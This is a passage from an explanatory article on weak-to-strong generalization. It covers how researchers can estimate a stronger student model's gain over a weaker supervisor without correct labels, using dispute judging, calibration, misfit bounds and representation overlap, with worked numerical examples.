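The formula saves labelling work. On a test of 1,000 questions with a *d* of 20%, a judge needs to examine only the 200 disputed ones. If the student wins 80% of them, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, the same as if the judge had examined all 1,000. Judging 200 random questions would give a standard error of about 3 points, because only about 40 of them would be disputed.

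An outmatched supervisor is least able to judge these questions. On each one, the supervisor has already given an answer and a more capable model has given a different one. If the judge repeats the supervisor's answers, the student loses every dispute and appears to be *d* points worse.

A judge who is right in only some disputes shrinks the measured gain. Let *a* be the share of disputes that the judge decides correctly, and assume that it is the same whether the student or the supervisor is right. The judge then awards the student a share *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) of the disputes. Putting this into the formula in place of *q* gives

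measured gain = (2a − 1) × true gain

With a true gain of 12 points, a judge who is right 70% of the time would measure a gain of 4.8 points. A judge who is right half the time would measure zero whatever the student had learned, and one who is right less often would measure a loss. These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate whether the student is right or wrong. That is generous, because a judge with the supervisor's blind spots would be wrong more often when the student is right.

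Judging the disputes accurately gives the gain, which is the numerator of PGR. It doesn't give *s* or *w* separately, because it leaves out the questions on which both models made the same mistake, and it gives no information about *c*.

### Estimating correctness without the answers

A team with no judge could try to estimate which answers are right. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the student were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, and researchers could calculate *s* without labels.

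They would need a reason to believe the student is calibrated, and training on weak labels doesn't provide one. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's only by an amount that depends on how far their predictions diverge. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor therefore becomes overconfident too. In the paper's experiments with small language models, the larger students also tended to be worse calibrated.

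*Trust Functions* (2026) estimates the probability that each of the supervisor's labels is correct. A trust function takes features of the question and the supervisor's answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. By definition, it cannot need the correct label when in use. If the scores were accurate, their average over a test set would estimate *w*, and the scores on disputed yes-or-no questions would estimate *q*. But the original problem remains, because questions nobody can answer have no known correct labels to check the scores against.

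*CAVA* (2026) shows more clearly how far such estimates can go wrong. It flags image labels that are probably invalid, estimates without true labels what share of its flags are correct, and compares that estimate with the real share. On benchmarks with artificial errors that fit its assumptions, the estimate was within 1.5 points. On images labelled by people, it was 15 to 57 points too low. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, but people make most of their mistakes on ambiguous images. Underestimating is the safer error in this application, but in weak-to-strong training, too, an estimate that works with simulated mistakes may fail with a human supervisor's.

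Consistency gives a firmer but more limited check. If a model answers "true" to both a claim and its negation in 10% of pairs, one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so its accuracy over all the answers is at most 95%. Researchers can calculate this limit without knowing which answers are right. Burns and colleagues list consistency among the properties researchers might measure without ground truth. But a student that has learned to repeat its supervisor's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

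### Bounding the gain by the misfit

Under some assumptions, disagreement guarantees an improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict numbers and measure error by squared loss, the average squared difference between a prediction and the true value. They call the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions the misfit. Their main result is

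student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which researchers can compute without ground truth.

The proof is geometric, and a test with two inputs illustrates it. The true values are 0 and 0, and the supervisor predicts 3 and 4, so we can plot the truth at (0, 0) and the supervisor at (3, 4). The student can predict any value for the first input but always predicts 0 for the second, so its possible predictions form the horizontal axis. Training on the supervisor's labels moves the student to the point on that axis nearest the supervisor, (3, 0). The three points form a right triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the supervisor's squared distance from the truth (25) equals the student's (9) plus the misfit (16). The student did better than the supervisor because it could not reproduce the supervisor's mistake on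 the second input.

The general result depends on these conditions:

- The student could represent the truth exactly, which theorists call realizability. In the example, the point (0, 0) is on the axis.
- The student's possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also possible. This holds if researchers train only a final linear layer on fixed features, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole network.
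- Error and misfit are both squared losses.
- Training finds the student that fits the supervisor's labels best over the whole population of inputs.

If realizability fails, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the supervisor in the example had been right, so the truth was (3, 4). The student would still end up at (3, 0) and the misfit would still be 16, but the student would now be worse than the supervisor by 16. Researchers without ground truth would observe the same thing in both cases.

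Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that cannot quite match the truth and trains on a finite number of examples. It adds error terms that disappear as the student's best possible fit improves and the number of weak labels grows. One term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it requires 16 times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

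Later papers relax the conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also replace the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. Yao, Yang and colleagues recover the guarantee for another measure of error by adding an assumption about the models' confidence. For ordinary classification, they prove that the student's error differs from its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. Like the range from −*d* to *d*, this bound limits the size of the difference but doesn't determine whether the student's error is higher or lower.

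*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assumes neither convexity nor realizability. It shows that, averaged over the randomness of training, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error, minus the misfit, plus a leftover term. That term is small if the student's predictions are close to the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Researchers can use the result to understand when weak-to-strong training works, but they can't compute the guaranteed gain for a task without ground truth, because the formula for the leftover term also contains the distance between the student and the true answers.

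Even when the guarantee holds in full, it gives only the numerator of PGR. Under realizability, the best possible model has no error, so the theory assumes an ideal ceiling of zero error. PGR is then the fall in error from supervisor to student divided by the supervisor's error. In the triangle example this is 16 / 25, or 64%. If the supervisor had been at (9.2, 4), the misfit would still have been 16, but the supervisor's error would have been about 100 and PGR only 16%. Nobody could tell these two cases apart without ground truth.

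### Predicting the trend from representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) take a different approach in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They estimate how far the student falls short of the ceiling model by comparing the models' representations, the internal numbers into which each model converts an input. They argue that the student copies its supervisor's mistakes when the student's own representations can express them. A mistake hurts the student if it falls within what the strong model can learn from its representations but the weak model can't learn from its own.

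Xue and colleagues measure the overlap between those two regions as ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖. P_w describes the patterns that the weak model's main representations can express, I − P_w describes what they miss, and P_s picks out the part of what they miss that the strong model can express. Researchers can compute this measure from the two models and unlabelled inputs. In the theory, a smaller value means a tighter limit on the squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's.

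Xue and colleagues tested the measure on 8 datasets, with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models.

| Task | Strong model | Weak models | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final layer |
| Moral judgements in text | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Final layer |
| Language tasks | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

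They report a strong correlation between the measure and the student's test error in all three settings. The correlation held even when they trained the whole of Qwen-7B, which the theory does not cover. Among the weak models with smaller representations in that experiment, the measure still predicted the student's error, while representation size predicted it poorly.

The measure has four adjustable settings, two for the strong model and two that all the weak models share. Choosing the values that best predict the students' errors would require correct labels, so a team without those labels would have to reuse settings from another task.

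Their theory also suggests that researchers should measure *d* and the misfit on inputs that the student has not trained on. In one worked example, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student fits its labels almost perfectly on the training examples, but the student's error on new examples is only 0.16. The student has absorbed the supervisor's mistakes in a way that doesn't affect its answers to other inputs. Disagreement on the training examples would be close to zero, so a researcher who measured it there could wrongly conclude that the student had learned nothing beyond its supervisor.

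In each experiment, Xue and colleagues kept the strong model fixed and changed the weak one, so the ceiling on each dataset was the same for every student. The correlation can help someone choose among supervisors by showing which is likely to produce the better student, but it doesn't give the student's accuracy. Turning the measure into a limit on the shortfall also requires the average squared size of the correct labels, and the ceiling model's own error remains a separate quantity. The theory gives an upper limit with error terms, so it can't establish that the shortfall is exactly zero, which would make *R* and PGR both 100% whatever the ceiling was.

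A label-free measure of the shortfall also can't confirm that the ceiling is above the floor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified network that, without pretraining, a strong model trained on ground truth can do worse than the weak supervisor. PGR would then have a negative denominator. The paper also tests hundreds of Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different stages of pretraining, and finds that students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. A fully pretrained model is much more likely to have a ceiling above its supervisor's score, but measuring how far above still requires correct labels.
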